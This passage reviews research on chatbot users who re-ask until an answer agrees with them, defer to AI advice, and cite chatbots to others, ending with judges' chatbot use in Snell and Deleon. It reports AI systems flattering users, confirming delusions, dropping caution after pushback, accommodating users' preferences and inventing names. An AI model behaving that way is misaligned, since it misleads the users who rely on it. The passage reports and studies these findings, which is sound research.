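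Much like the woman, these participants saw several random results, kept the best and presented it as the outcome. Seeing the number they wanted seems to have made the false report feel more honest. A chatbot user needs even less of an excuse, since there is no rule that the first answer counts, and the chatbot really did give the answer in the screenshot. If people hold back because they want to feel honest, selection should be more common with chatbots than with dice. The die game can't confirm this, and its players wanted money, while many chatbot users want only to be right.

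In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argues that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only as far as they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Asking a chatbot again makes such justifications easy to find, because each new answer can come with its own fluent argument.

### Questions that lean towards an answer

A user may not need to ask again if the question already leans towards the answer they want. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of this with 9,906 people. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned in one direction, and they tended to lean towards what the writer already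 believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). Another 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had written the search term to confirm their beliefs, and leaving those people out barely changed the result.

Leung and Urminsky tested how the slant of a query affects beliefs by assigning search terms at random. Some people searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad", and afterwards their beliefs differed accordingly. Across six topics, the gap ranged from 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. In another study, 774 people read answers that ChatGPT 3.5 had given to similar pairs of opposite queries. On gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy, the two groups' beliefs ended up about half a standard deviation apart, even though the answers included the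 opposing view. The gap was much smaller than with Google for nuclear energy, larger for crime and about the same for gas prices.

The effect extended to decisions. Of 346 Dutch students, some searched for the health benefits of caffeine and others for its risks, and then each chose an energy drink to take home. Among those who searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who searched for risks.

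Leung and Urminsky had 130 people look up caffeine using their own search terms, and prompted half of them to search a second time. The correlation between their beliefs before and after was 0.58 with one search and 0.73 with two. This gives no sign that people used the second search to correct the first, though the study is too small to show that it made matters worse. Another 431 people considered how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. The gap between the benefits and risks groups was 0.87 points when they did this before searching and 1.67 when they did it only afterwards.

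Changing the answers worked better in a study of age and mental ability, in which 793 people asked a custom chatbot built on ChatGPT a question of their own. One version gave the most relevant answer, and the other gave a balanced answer with several perspectives. Both were limited to about 250 words. People who read the balanced answers ended up with a more positive view of how mental abilities change with age, averaging 3.98 compared with 3.40, and found their answers about as useful and relevant as the other group did. The study doesn't show that the balanced answers made people's beliefs more accurate.

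Leung and Urminsky expect broader answers to help people who want to learn but have asked a narrow question. They note that this might fail with people who resist changing their minds. Someone who keeps asking until the chatbot agrees may well be resisting, and can still post only the passage of a balanced answer that supports their side.

A third party who is shown a chatbot's answer also doesn't know whether the question was leading. A landlord who learns that the tenant asked only once still doesn't know whether the tenant asked "How much notice does the law require?" or "The law requires 30 days' notice, doesn't it?"

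*The Chat-Chamber Effect* (Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos, 2025) examined whether people check an answer that fits what they expect. The researchers asked 114 people in India and Ireland to identify openly LGBTQIA+ elected politicians, using either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google. One question in India was whether the country had ever elected such a person to a state legislature, and when. It had, and 24 of 25 Google users found the right answer, compared with 3 of 25 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT told 16 of the other 22 that no such person had ever been elected and gave the remaining 6 invented names.

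Since each person wrote their own prompt, these results resemble 25 draws with varied wording. Anyone comparing them would have seen that ChatGPT gave no consistent answer. The participants had little chance to notice, because the researchers told them to stay in one conversation. The experiment therefore shows how people treat a single answer, but not how they ask again for another.

The researchers then interviewed 23 participants, and several had believed false answers because they sounded plausible. One had never heard of the politician ChatGPT named, but reasoned that the answer had to be true because the election date fell within the period covered by ChatGPT's training data. Another was surprised to learn from ChatGPT how visible LGBTQIA+ people were in Indian politics and told friends about it, a rare recorded case of someone passing a chatbot's answer on to others. The interviewees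 were volunteers, nearly all in their twenties, and ChatGPT 3.5 is a very old model, so the interviews can't show how common such behaviour is.

*Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on reasoning with an AI over several rounds, which is somewhat closer to repeated questioning. In the preliminary results, people's overall beliefs still favoured what they had thought before. Neither working with the AI nor guidance on how to prompt it made a significant difference.

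None of these experiments combined a regenerate button, an answer people hoped for and someone to show it to. The argument that users stop asking once a chatbot agrees with them therefore relies on how people behave with test strips, coins, dice and search terms. Those studies don't measure how often people do this with a chatbot.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

People can defer to a chatbot's very first answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these details wrong almost every time. The researchers deliberately chose questions the model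 would get wrong, because following good advice is sensible and so wouldn't show whether people defer when they shouldn't.

In the first experiment, the model answered live. After that, the researchers showed anyone who asked one of three recorded wrong answers, picked at random. In the fourth study, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking. Some participants in the later studies earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

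| Study | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (AI answer unrequested) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (AI answer unrequested) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

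In every study, people with access to the AI almost never declined to answer. They answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so the AI must have displaced some right answers they would have given on their own. They were also much more confident. In Study 2, where nobody was paid for accuracy, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it.

Payment helped a little. In Study 3, people who stood to win or lose money consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the rest, and they got more answers right. But they still seldom declined, which cost them money. The averages for Study 2 imply that paid participants lost about six cents a question with the AI and about one cent without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but the data did not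 support this. In some comparisons, payment made people slightly more willing to decline, whether or not they had the AI.

The experiments used a single kind of question and an AI that was almost always wrong. It is an open question whether people would give up "I don't know" as readily with an AI that is usually right, though doing so would then be less harmful. The participants also had no reason to hope that the turtle was a particular colour, so they were more like a third-party reader with no stake in the answer than a person who asks repeatedly and picks an answer.

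### Trust in an assistant that keeps getting it wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people learn to distrust a chatbot that misleads them, but only if someone tells them the right answers. In the first two experiments, university students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability, facts and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5 before answering again. The researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer they had chosen. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

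The third experiment dropped the adviser that was right half the time and made the fifth question harder for the AI to win. The table shows how many students adopted the adviser's answer to that question after a conversation.

| Students on the fifth question | Right answers revealed after each question | Adviser always right before | Adviser right half the time before | Adviser always wrong before |
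|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Right and very sure of it | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Right and very sure of it | No | 38% | – | 48% |

When students learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed a reliable adviser much more than an unreliable one. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no difference. Confident students even followed the adviser that had always been wrong slightly more often, at 48% compared with 38%, though the gap could be chance. Trust began high and fell only when students saw evidence of errors, rather than building up slowly as the adviser proved reliable.

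Students had some sense of whether the advice was good. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, which they usually felt sure about, 84% followed it if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. Without feedback, they estimated that the unreliable adviser had made more errors than the reliable one, but this did not stop them from following it on the last question.

In everyday use, people seldom find out whether a chatbot's answer was right. They often ask about things they don't know, and the consequences of advice on a career or a quarrel may take years to appear, if they ever do. A user who stops asking once the chatbot agrees may judge its answers by their own opinion instead, counting agreement as correct and disagreement as a mistake. They could then keep trusting the chatbot no matter how many errors it made.

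The high persuasion figures should be discounted somewhat, because an ordinary chatbot isn't instructed to win the argument no matter what. In the fourth experiment, however, human advisers also had a set position to argue for, and students followed them 65% of the time, compared with 83% for the AI. A good record also helped the AI more than it helped the humans.

### Liking the advice without acting on it

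A study of charitable giving seems to show the opposite. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers, and the lottery paid out real money according to the winner's decision.

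People rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and the differences were not statistically significant. The evidence for no effect is only weak to moderate, and the figures are compatible with the AI lowering the average donation by as much as £10 or not lowering it.

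People's prior knowledge and preferences explain much of the contrast with the other experiments. Few people remember the colour of a cartoon turtle, so most could accept almost any answer. Jones and colleagues found that students were harder to persuade the more confident they had been. The donors were deciding what to do with their own money rather than looking for a fact, and those who talked to an adviser had already stated a preference. The AI explicitly or implicitly affirmed that preference in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. If an adviser endorses what someone already intends, following the advice and ignoring it lead to the same donation. The result therefore doesn't show that people resist AI advice they dislike, because the donors received so little of it.

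The study also shows how much a conversation can change the chatbot's answer. When the researchers put the donation question to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 draws, which puts its answer share close to 100%. In conversation with participants, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Maier and colleagues attribute this to the model accommodating the user's perspective. A user who wants permission to keep most of the money might therefore regenerate the answer many times without success, but get a sympathetic answer simply by talking about what they had in mind.

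Given these results, a high rating is poor evidence that someone deferred to an adviser, since people can call an adviser convincing because it agreed with them. In both the AI and the human conversations, participants who found their adviser more agreeable also found it less manipulative. The woman with the engagement party may likewise trust the fourth answer more than the first three because it agrees with her.

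### Readers who see only the answer

Third-party readers can't regenerate the answer in the original conversation or ask the chatbot for its reasons. The closest evidence about them comes from the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which some students had no conversation. They saw only a one-line statement, labelled as coming from the LLM Assistant, that a particular answer was correct, with no reason given.

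On the last question, the assistant's hint was always wrong and contradicted a right answer that the student had given with about 95% confidence. Among students who received no feedback, 19% switched if the assistant's earlier hints had been right and 16% if they had been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate the rate of switching by chance as half of a person's remaining doubt, or 2.5% at this confidence. A bare statement from an AI therefore led perhaps one student in seven to abandon a right answer they would otherwise have kept. Among students who received feedback, 25% switched after right hints and 6% after wrong ones.

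Conversations persuaded 42% of students across all conditions, compared with 17% for the hints. A screenshot falls between the two, since it usually contains an argument but no replies to the reader's objections. Screenshots may also persuade more people than these figures suggest, because the AI challenged the students on the question they felt surest about, whereas many readers of a screenshot will have no firm view.

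The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of naming an AI. No group saw the same line under a person's name or with no source, so some students may have switched just because something on the screen contradicted them. Marcoccia and colleagues' fourth study shows that people adopt an AI's answer they never asked for, but it likewise doesn't show whether they would have treated a stranger's answer differently.

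In both experiments, participants also got the answer straight from the researchers. The landlord gets it from a tenant who wants to win, and the relatives get it from a woman who is angry with her sister. Anyone who knows these motives has reason to wonder how many times the person asked. The experiments gave participants no such reason, so the results cannot show whether it would have made them more sceptical.

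## What usage records show

In the experiments, researchers decided what people asked and usually what the AI answered. Usage records show what people do with chatbots on their own. The woman who asked about her sister would leave behind four chatbot conversations, a screenshot on her phone and a post in the family group chat, but most records hold only one of these.

### Counting repeated questions

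A company that runs a chatbot can count regenerations directly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), a paper on the chatbot platform Chai, defines a retry rate as the share of responses that users asked to regenerate at least once, and lists it as a measure of engagement. A response counts once however often the user regenerates it, so the rate doesn't measure how long anyone kept trying.

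Outside researchers mostly rely on public collections of conversations. One of them, WildChat, comes from a website that gave people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their chats collected. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), WildChat's logs include the time of every reply and a scrambled version of the user's internet address, but no ratings. A researcher can look for the same question sent twice from the same address, though several people may share an address.

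*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) traced how WildChat users reworked their prompts for stories. When it could match a prompt to an earlier one, the earlier prompt was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. Counting repeats only within single conversations would miss nearly all of this reworking. It would also miss the woman's repeats, because she started a new conversation each time.

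Counting repeated prompts across conversations has the opposite problem, because many repeats don't come from a person asking again. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in such templated traffic after September 2024, which look more like software sending prompts than people typing them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) shows that duplicates are also common in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models and the source of the LMSYS-Chat collection. Those duplicates may come from many different people asking the same popular question. Repeated prompts in these collections are therefore not a reliable measure of how often people ask again to get a different answer.

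### Why people ask again

We can learn more from what users type than from which buttons they press. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat. They looked for praise, complaints that the answer was wrong, requests for clarification and rephrased requests for a better answer. The user's second message contained at least one of these in 30 of 34 WildChat conversations and 43 of 74 from LMSYS-Chat. Praise was rare. The LMSYS-Chat figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because an earlier team had already found feedback in those conversations. Software can't yet reliably extend the count to more conversations. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, caught only 36% of the feedback messages when it read whole conversations.

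These labels show that users were dissatisfied, but often don't show what they were dissatisfied with. Someone who rephrases a question after the chatbot says no may dislike the answer, or may think the chatbot misread the question. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives two examples of people who repeated a request without explaining why. One asked for ideas for prompts to design phone wallpaper, then sent the same request with the word "Best" added. The other asked for 20 more themes for a summer camp, and then for 20 more. The first user seems to have been disappointed, while the second may have liked the themes and wanted a longer list. The coding scheme in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) has a single tag for any request to regenerate all or part of an answer, whether the user wants a shorter poem or a different verdict.

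Some people ask again to avoid being flattered. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Reddit users advise one another to open a fresh account or a temporary chat and word the question carefully to get a more impartial answer. Anyone who follows this advice leaves the same record as the woman did, with one question in several new conversations, and differs from her only in how they respond when the new answer goes against them.

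Students also restart conversations to recover from a bad answer. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a year of ChatGPT histories from 36 American undergraduates, totaling 10,536 messages. They treat rephrasing, adding context and starting over as skills that students learn through use, and call them "repair literacy". A record of a regeneration shows that the user wanted another answer, but it doesn't establish why.

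### A button label in published papers

Early versions of ChatGPT had a button labelled "Regenerate response", and those words have turned up in academic papers. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville maintains Academ-AI, a collection of papers that appear to contain undeclared chatbot text. In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) reports that 58 of the first 500 papers (11.6%) included the label.

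The button's label was on the screen whether or not anyone pressed it, so its presence in a paper doesn't show that the authors kept asking for new answers. According to Glynn, authors copied it by accident along with the answer above it. In one published correction, the authors said they had used ChatGPT to edit the English of some new passages and had overlooked the phrase in their haste. Even if they had pressed the button, they would probably have been choosing between wordings of the same findings.

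The 11.6% isn't a share of all papers either, because Glynn found most of the collection by searching Google Scholar for phrases typical of chatbots. That search would miss papers whose authors removed such phrases when proofreading what they had pasted.

The collection has more evidence of people deferring to chatbots than of people asking again for a different answer. In one paper, the label appeared in the reference list. That prompted a check of all 76 references, and 18 seemed not to exist. Glynn thinks a chatbot probably invented them, although the retraction notice mentions only the writing tool Grammarly. If Glynn is right, the authors gave readers a chatbot's answer without checking it, and peer reviewers let it through.

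### Treating a chatbot as an authority

The largest study of how users defer to a chatbot covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments with the AI's or lead them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential", because a transcript seldom shows what the user later believed or did.

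Two of their measures, each with four levels, relate to deference. *Authority projection* means the user treats the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. *Reality distortion potential* means the conversation could leave the user with distorted beliefs about the world.

| Level | Authority projection | Reality distortion potential |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user treats the AI as a tool or a peer | The AI is accurate and corrects misunderstandings |
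| Mild | The user sometimes treats the AI as an expert in a particular field | The AI flatters the user or lets small errors pass |
| Moderate | The user regularly ranks the AI's judgment above their own | The AI endorses questionable beliefs or gives biased information |
| Severe | The user submits to the AI as a sovereign or divine authority | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information |

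To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest and described what happened in them, and software grouped similar descriptions.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two kinds of disempowerment potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations, as did severe authority projection. Rates were much higher for personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, which include the question about the sister, had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

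Sharma and colleagues also sorted 539 conversations by the role that users gave the AI. The most common role was expert, mentor or adviser, with titles such as "Sensei". In the next largest group, users treated the AI as their servant. This is the reverse of authority projection, so the classifier had mislabeled these conversations. In smaller groups, users addressed the AI as a master or owner, a spiritual or divine being, or a parent or partner.

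The summaries describe users who repeatedly asked "am I wrong" or "who is right" and accepted the verdict. In one group of severe cases, people who believed they had a special cosmic role treated each confirmation as independent evidence, and many also cited answers from other chatbots. In another group, on medical and conspiracy claims, the AI dropped its caution after users pushed back. These cases come close to asking until the chatbot agrees and then stopping, but a model wrote the summaries, which cover only selected groups and don't show how often this happens.

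In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the AI's advice or adopted its value judgments against their own values, but this is unsurprising because the classifier identified those cases partly by users' expressions of regret.

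The ratings are consistent with people keeping the answers they like, but nobody in the sample was choosing between answers. Each rating also applied to a whole conversation, and the people who give ratings may be unusual. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a chat tool for software developers, rated only about 200 of some 36,000 turns.

More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that figure is hard to interpret because the scale has only four levels. A classifier that rated everything mild would also be within one level of every human rating except severe. The screening step filtered out a little over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. False alarms also matter because severe ratings are rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would make up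 about two thirds of the 0.076% of conversations rated severe. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise, and they expect other companies' chatbots to have different ones.

The study's main limitation for understanding repeated asking is that it examined each conversation in isolation. The woman's four attempts would have counted as four separate conversations, in three of which the chatbot disagreed with her. Her post in the group chat would not have appeared. She could also cite the chatbot without regarding it as a master or even a mentor, as long as she expected her relatives to be impressed.

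### Calling in a bot to settle an argument

Some people consult a chatbot in front of their audience. On the social network X, anyone can tag the chatbot Grok in a reply, and it answers in the same thread. Other readers can then see both the question and the answer, while a cropped screenshot may not show both. They can also ask the question again themselves.

"@grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users turning to Grok for fact-checks during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. *@Grok Is This True?* counts 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

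People tag Grok more often to get information or check a claim than to settle a dispute. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used a model to sort 169,137 messages sent to Grok from March to May 2025 by purpose. The model classed 36.6% as requests for information, 17.8% as requests to verify a claim and 12.5% as debate. Debate included questions such as "Who is right?" and requests for supporting arguments, but also questions such as whether Messi or Ronaldo was the better footballer. Users with several messages in the sample were more likely to be debating than those with only one (18.6% compared with 10.3%). Since this was a random sample of messages, it can't show how often a person asked Grok the same thing twice.

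*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) concludes from 182,707 threads that users often call on Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in political disputes. In one thread, a user asked Grok which of three Nigerian politicians it would vote for based on competence, capacity and credibility. Grok chose Peter Obi, and another user replied that anyone who couldn't appreciate this was an enemy of the nation. The researchers grouped the threads by topic and read examples, so they could show that politics dominated, but not what share of users wanted a ruling.

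Some users already have a view when they ask. Wack and Warren (*Fact-check?*, 2026) collected 47,899 verification requests to Grok from January and February 2026. A model classified 24.4% as rhetorical or containing no question, and the researchers noticed people tagging the bot to mock a post's author. Such mockery can backfire, because Grok rated 51.4% of the posts true when it gave a true-or-false verdict. Only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, so readers of the rest had little to check except the verdict. The records don't show whether the people who asked accepted the verdicts.

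People can also improve their chances of a welcome answer by choosing which bot to ask. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. The two bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Someone who asked both could therefore pick the verdict on about one such post in seven. However, the partisan difference may come from habit or trust, and the figures don't show that anyone asked both bots and kept the answer they preferred.

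In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reported in the same study, fact-checks by the bots made people's beliefs more accurate. But reactions to Grok's fact-checks split along party lines when people knew that they came from Grok. Bobek and colleagues found that the median reply from Grok had only 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies.

People may cite a chatbot to avoid an argument as much as to win one. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 100 replies that corrected false claims. Within 24 hours, 72% of the corrections people made in their own name drew a personal attack, compared with none of those made through Grok. Caramancion didn't assign people to a method, so those who tagged Grok may have been more polite or picked calmer threads.

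### Citing a chatbot in private

Conversations in family chats, offices and doctors' surgeries don't appear in public threads. *But ChatGPT Said…*, a campaign page from Stop Citing AI, asks people not to copy and send others a chatbot's answer as if it were authoritative. Someone evidently met the habit often enough to make a website about it, but the page doesn't measure how common the habit is.

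*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) asked people who shared their ChatGPT histories what they used it for, and 71% named learning and education. That figure doesn't show how many quoted ChatGPT to someone else, such as a doctor. A survey could measure how often people ask again and cite the answer they prefer by asking about the last time they showed a chatbot's answer to another person, how many times they had asked, and whether they had mentioned the other answers. Some respondents would not realise they had been selective, just as few of Leung and Urminsky's participants said they had slanted their searches on purpose.

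### What a complete record would need

A user's own ChatGPT history comes closer to a complete record than any public collection. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) explains that ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree. Regenerating an answer adds a second answer beside the first, and editing an earlier message starts a new branch. The researchers kept only one branch so that they could read the conversation from start to finish, but anyone studying how users choose among answers would also need the discarded ones. The histories in *Bowling with ChatGPT* could also include a list of the conversations that users had shared through ChatGPT, if the donors agreed to provide it, though that list would not include screenshots.

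A log of the whole sequence would have to contain every answer the user received, including those from new conversations, other accounts and other chatbots. It would also have to show which answer the user passed on, to whom, and what the user said about it. The user's prior view is harder to get. The wording of a question may hint at it, but by the second request the first answer may already have changed the user's mind. Researchers would need to ask for that view before the first request, and being asked might make people more careful than usual.

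Such a log would make it easy to see whether users stop when the chatbot agrees with them. Suppose each answer has a 25% chance of being yes, and many users who want a yes will each ask up to four times, stopping if they get one. About 25% of their first answers will be yes, compared with 68% of their last answers. If they stopped for reasons unrelated to the answer, both figures would be about 25%. A gap could still have an innocent cause, since people also ask again when an answer looks wrong, like the nurse with the implausible dose. The citation would help distinguish these cases, because the log would show whether the user told the reader about the earlier negative answers.

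## Judges and researchers who put the question more than once

Few chatbot users leave a full record of what they asked and which answer they kept. Some judges and researchers record more of this, because they have to show others how they reached a conclusion. Kevin Newsom, an American appeals judge, published two such records in 2024. In the first, he took one answer to each question. In the second, he asked three chatbots the same question ten times each and printed every answer.

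### What counts as landscaping

James Snell had sunk a trampoline into the ground inside a retaining wall and finished it with a wooden cap. When he was sued over a child's injury, his insurer refused to defend him. The Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered the dispute in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). Coverage seemed to depend on whether the work was "landscaping", a word the policy didn't define. Judge Newsom joined the court's ruling and wrote a separate opinion, called a concurrence, on how he had looked for the word's ordinary meaning.

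Dictionaries didn't settle whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. Some definitions focused on plants, while others included any change to the visible features of land. In photographs, the trampoline didn't look like landscaping to Newsom, but he couldn't say why and distrusted his reaction. One of his law clerks asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word. The answer included paths, fences and water features, built for looks or for use, which matched Newsom's sense of how people talk. He didn't want to accept it just because it agreed with him, so he and his clerk also asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered yes, and Google's Bard was more equivocal. Newsom concluded that the work "just might be" landscaping. The court never had to decide, because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational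 or playground equipment.

In *Snell*, Newsom asked each chatbot each question once, so he cited the answers he got rather than choosing among several. To guard against such choosing, he recommended publishing both the questions and the answers. He pointed out that judges who rely on dictionaries rarely explain how they picked one definition over the others, and a cynic would say they shop for the one that suits. A sceptical reader can at least check the other dictionaries, but nobody can look up chatbot answers that a judge discarded.

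### Thirty answers about a robbery

Three months later, in *United States v. Deleon*, Judge Rosenbaum (2024) upheld a longer sentence for a man who had robbed a shop in about a minute, pointing a gun at the cashier but never touching him. Federal guidelines call for extra punishment if a robber "physically restrained" anyone, and earlier decisions required the court to apply that rule here. Rosenbaum and Newsom both wrote separately that those decisions were wrong.

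No dictionary Newsom knew of defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT, which described holding someone down or using devices such as handcuffs, as he had expected. To check, he asked Claude and got much the same answer. He then asked Claude again, and the second answer was shorter and gave fewer examples. The difference bothered him, because a printed dictionary gives the same definition every time.

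On 9 August 2024 Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each. He opened a new chat every time because he realised he had earlier asked Claude twice in one conversation, where the first answer could have influenced the second. The thirty answers varied in length and examples, but he thought they shared a "common core", which was that physical restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some object. He printed all thirty in an appendix. A clerk also ran the question at temperature zero and got a similar definition, which contrasted physical measures with verbal commands and psychological tactics.

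Newsom agreed with the first answer he got but kept asking. Because he printed every answer, his agreement with the result doesn't mislead readers. One of Claude's answers, for example, lists blocking a person's path as a form of restraint. A prosecutor could have asked until such an answer appeared and quoted only that one. The appendix prints it with 29 others, so readers can judge how much weight it deserves.

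Newsom didn't have to write a concurrence, and a judge could leave out thirty answers that contradicted the judge's view. If judges publish only the experiments that support them, the published cases will be selective even if every appendix is complete. Nothing suggests that Newsom withheld results this way.

### What ten runs leave open

The variation ultimately reassured Newsom. He argued in *Deleon* that if every speaker of American English were asked what the phrase means, their answers would differ in the details but share a core, as the chatbots' answers did. But ten answers from ChatGPT are ten draws from one set of probabilities, not the views of ten speakers. How much they differ depends partly on the temperature, which the company sets. At a low temperature, each chatbot's ten answers would have been much more alike, even though nobody's use of English would have changed. Newsom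 himself attributed the variation to the default settings, which leaves little of it to be explained by differences in everyday speech.

If a model gives an answer 10% of the time, asking it ten times will also miss that answer about a third of the time. Newsom may have asked the wrong question, too. He asked for a definition, but the case depended on whether pointing a gun across a counter meets it. He acknowledged that other researchers put the facts of a case to the model, and wrote that he would accept a better question if there was one.

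A model can answer the trampoline question consistently without settling it, because another model may consistently disagree. In March 2025, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, asked two models Newsom's direct question about the trampoline ten times each. GPT-4 said yes eight times and leaned towards yes twice. Gemini 1.5, from the family that replaced Bard, leaned towards no all ten times, nearly always with the phrase "generally not considered". Google had replaced Bard three months before the court published *Snell*, so part of Newsom's evidence was already out of date by then.

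Nielsen and colleagues say Newsom's result could easily have changed with the choice of model or by chance, but their data support only the first claim. Neither Gemini nor GPT-4 switched sides in ten tries, so two judges who each asked only one of them would both have reported a solid common core, but opposite ones. No one can now check whether Bard's single equivocal answer was typical.

They also object that somebody has to decide what the core is. When they repeated the question about restraint, the thirty answers ran to nearly 2,000 words. Newsom had hoped that chatbots might leave judges less discretion than dictionaries do, but judges regain some of that discretion when they work out what thirty answers have in common. Their remedy is software that sends a question to several models many times and saves every answer.

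### Deciding first and asking afterwards

A judge can get a supporting answer without asking twice. Nielsen and colleagues cite an ethnographic study by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li (2024) of a court in Shenzhen, China, where judges decided the outcome of a case and then asked a model for reasons. The request already contained the conclusion, so the judges had no contrary answers to discard. Liu and Li warn that judges who review such reasons can easily overlook errors that support their decision. The reasons are also very weak evidence that the decision was right, since a model will usually argue for the opposite outcome if asked.

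The District of Columbia's appeals court decided *Ross v. United States* in February 2025. According to Nielsen and colleagues, a dissenting judge included answers from ChatGPT in the dissent and cited Newsom's first concurrence. Another judge, Howard, raised concerns about security, privacy, reliability and bias. The judges and clerks who used ChatGPT in the case appear to have used the ordinary chat page, which shows one answer at a time.

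*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) argues that judges shouldn't ask chatbots directly what a legal text means. Newsom favours asking because the training data contain a vast amount of ordinary people's writing. Waldon and colleagues call it a myth that these data reflect natural language use. They also deny that companies optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language, or that chatbots can accurately summarise the data they learned from. When asked about "landscaping", a chatbot composes a likely answer, as it would to any other question, without going back to count how people used the word. If that is the problem, asking the same question ten times doesn't solve it.

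Waldon and colleagues also set out to make chatbots give biased judgments of ordinary meaning, and report that extremely subtle changes in a judge's wording can lead to opposite results. They call this "prejudiced prompting" and note that the judge may not intend it. Repeating the same prompt thirty times can't reveal this bias, because it affects every answer.

They would rather have judges use chatbots to look for arguments about meaning that the judges have overlooked. A judge can weigh an argument on its merits, so it matters less how many times the chatbot was asked before it produced one. Nielsen and colleagues doubt that this is safe in an ordinary chat window, where the first answer a judge sees may anchor everything that follows.

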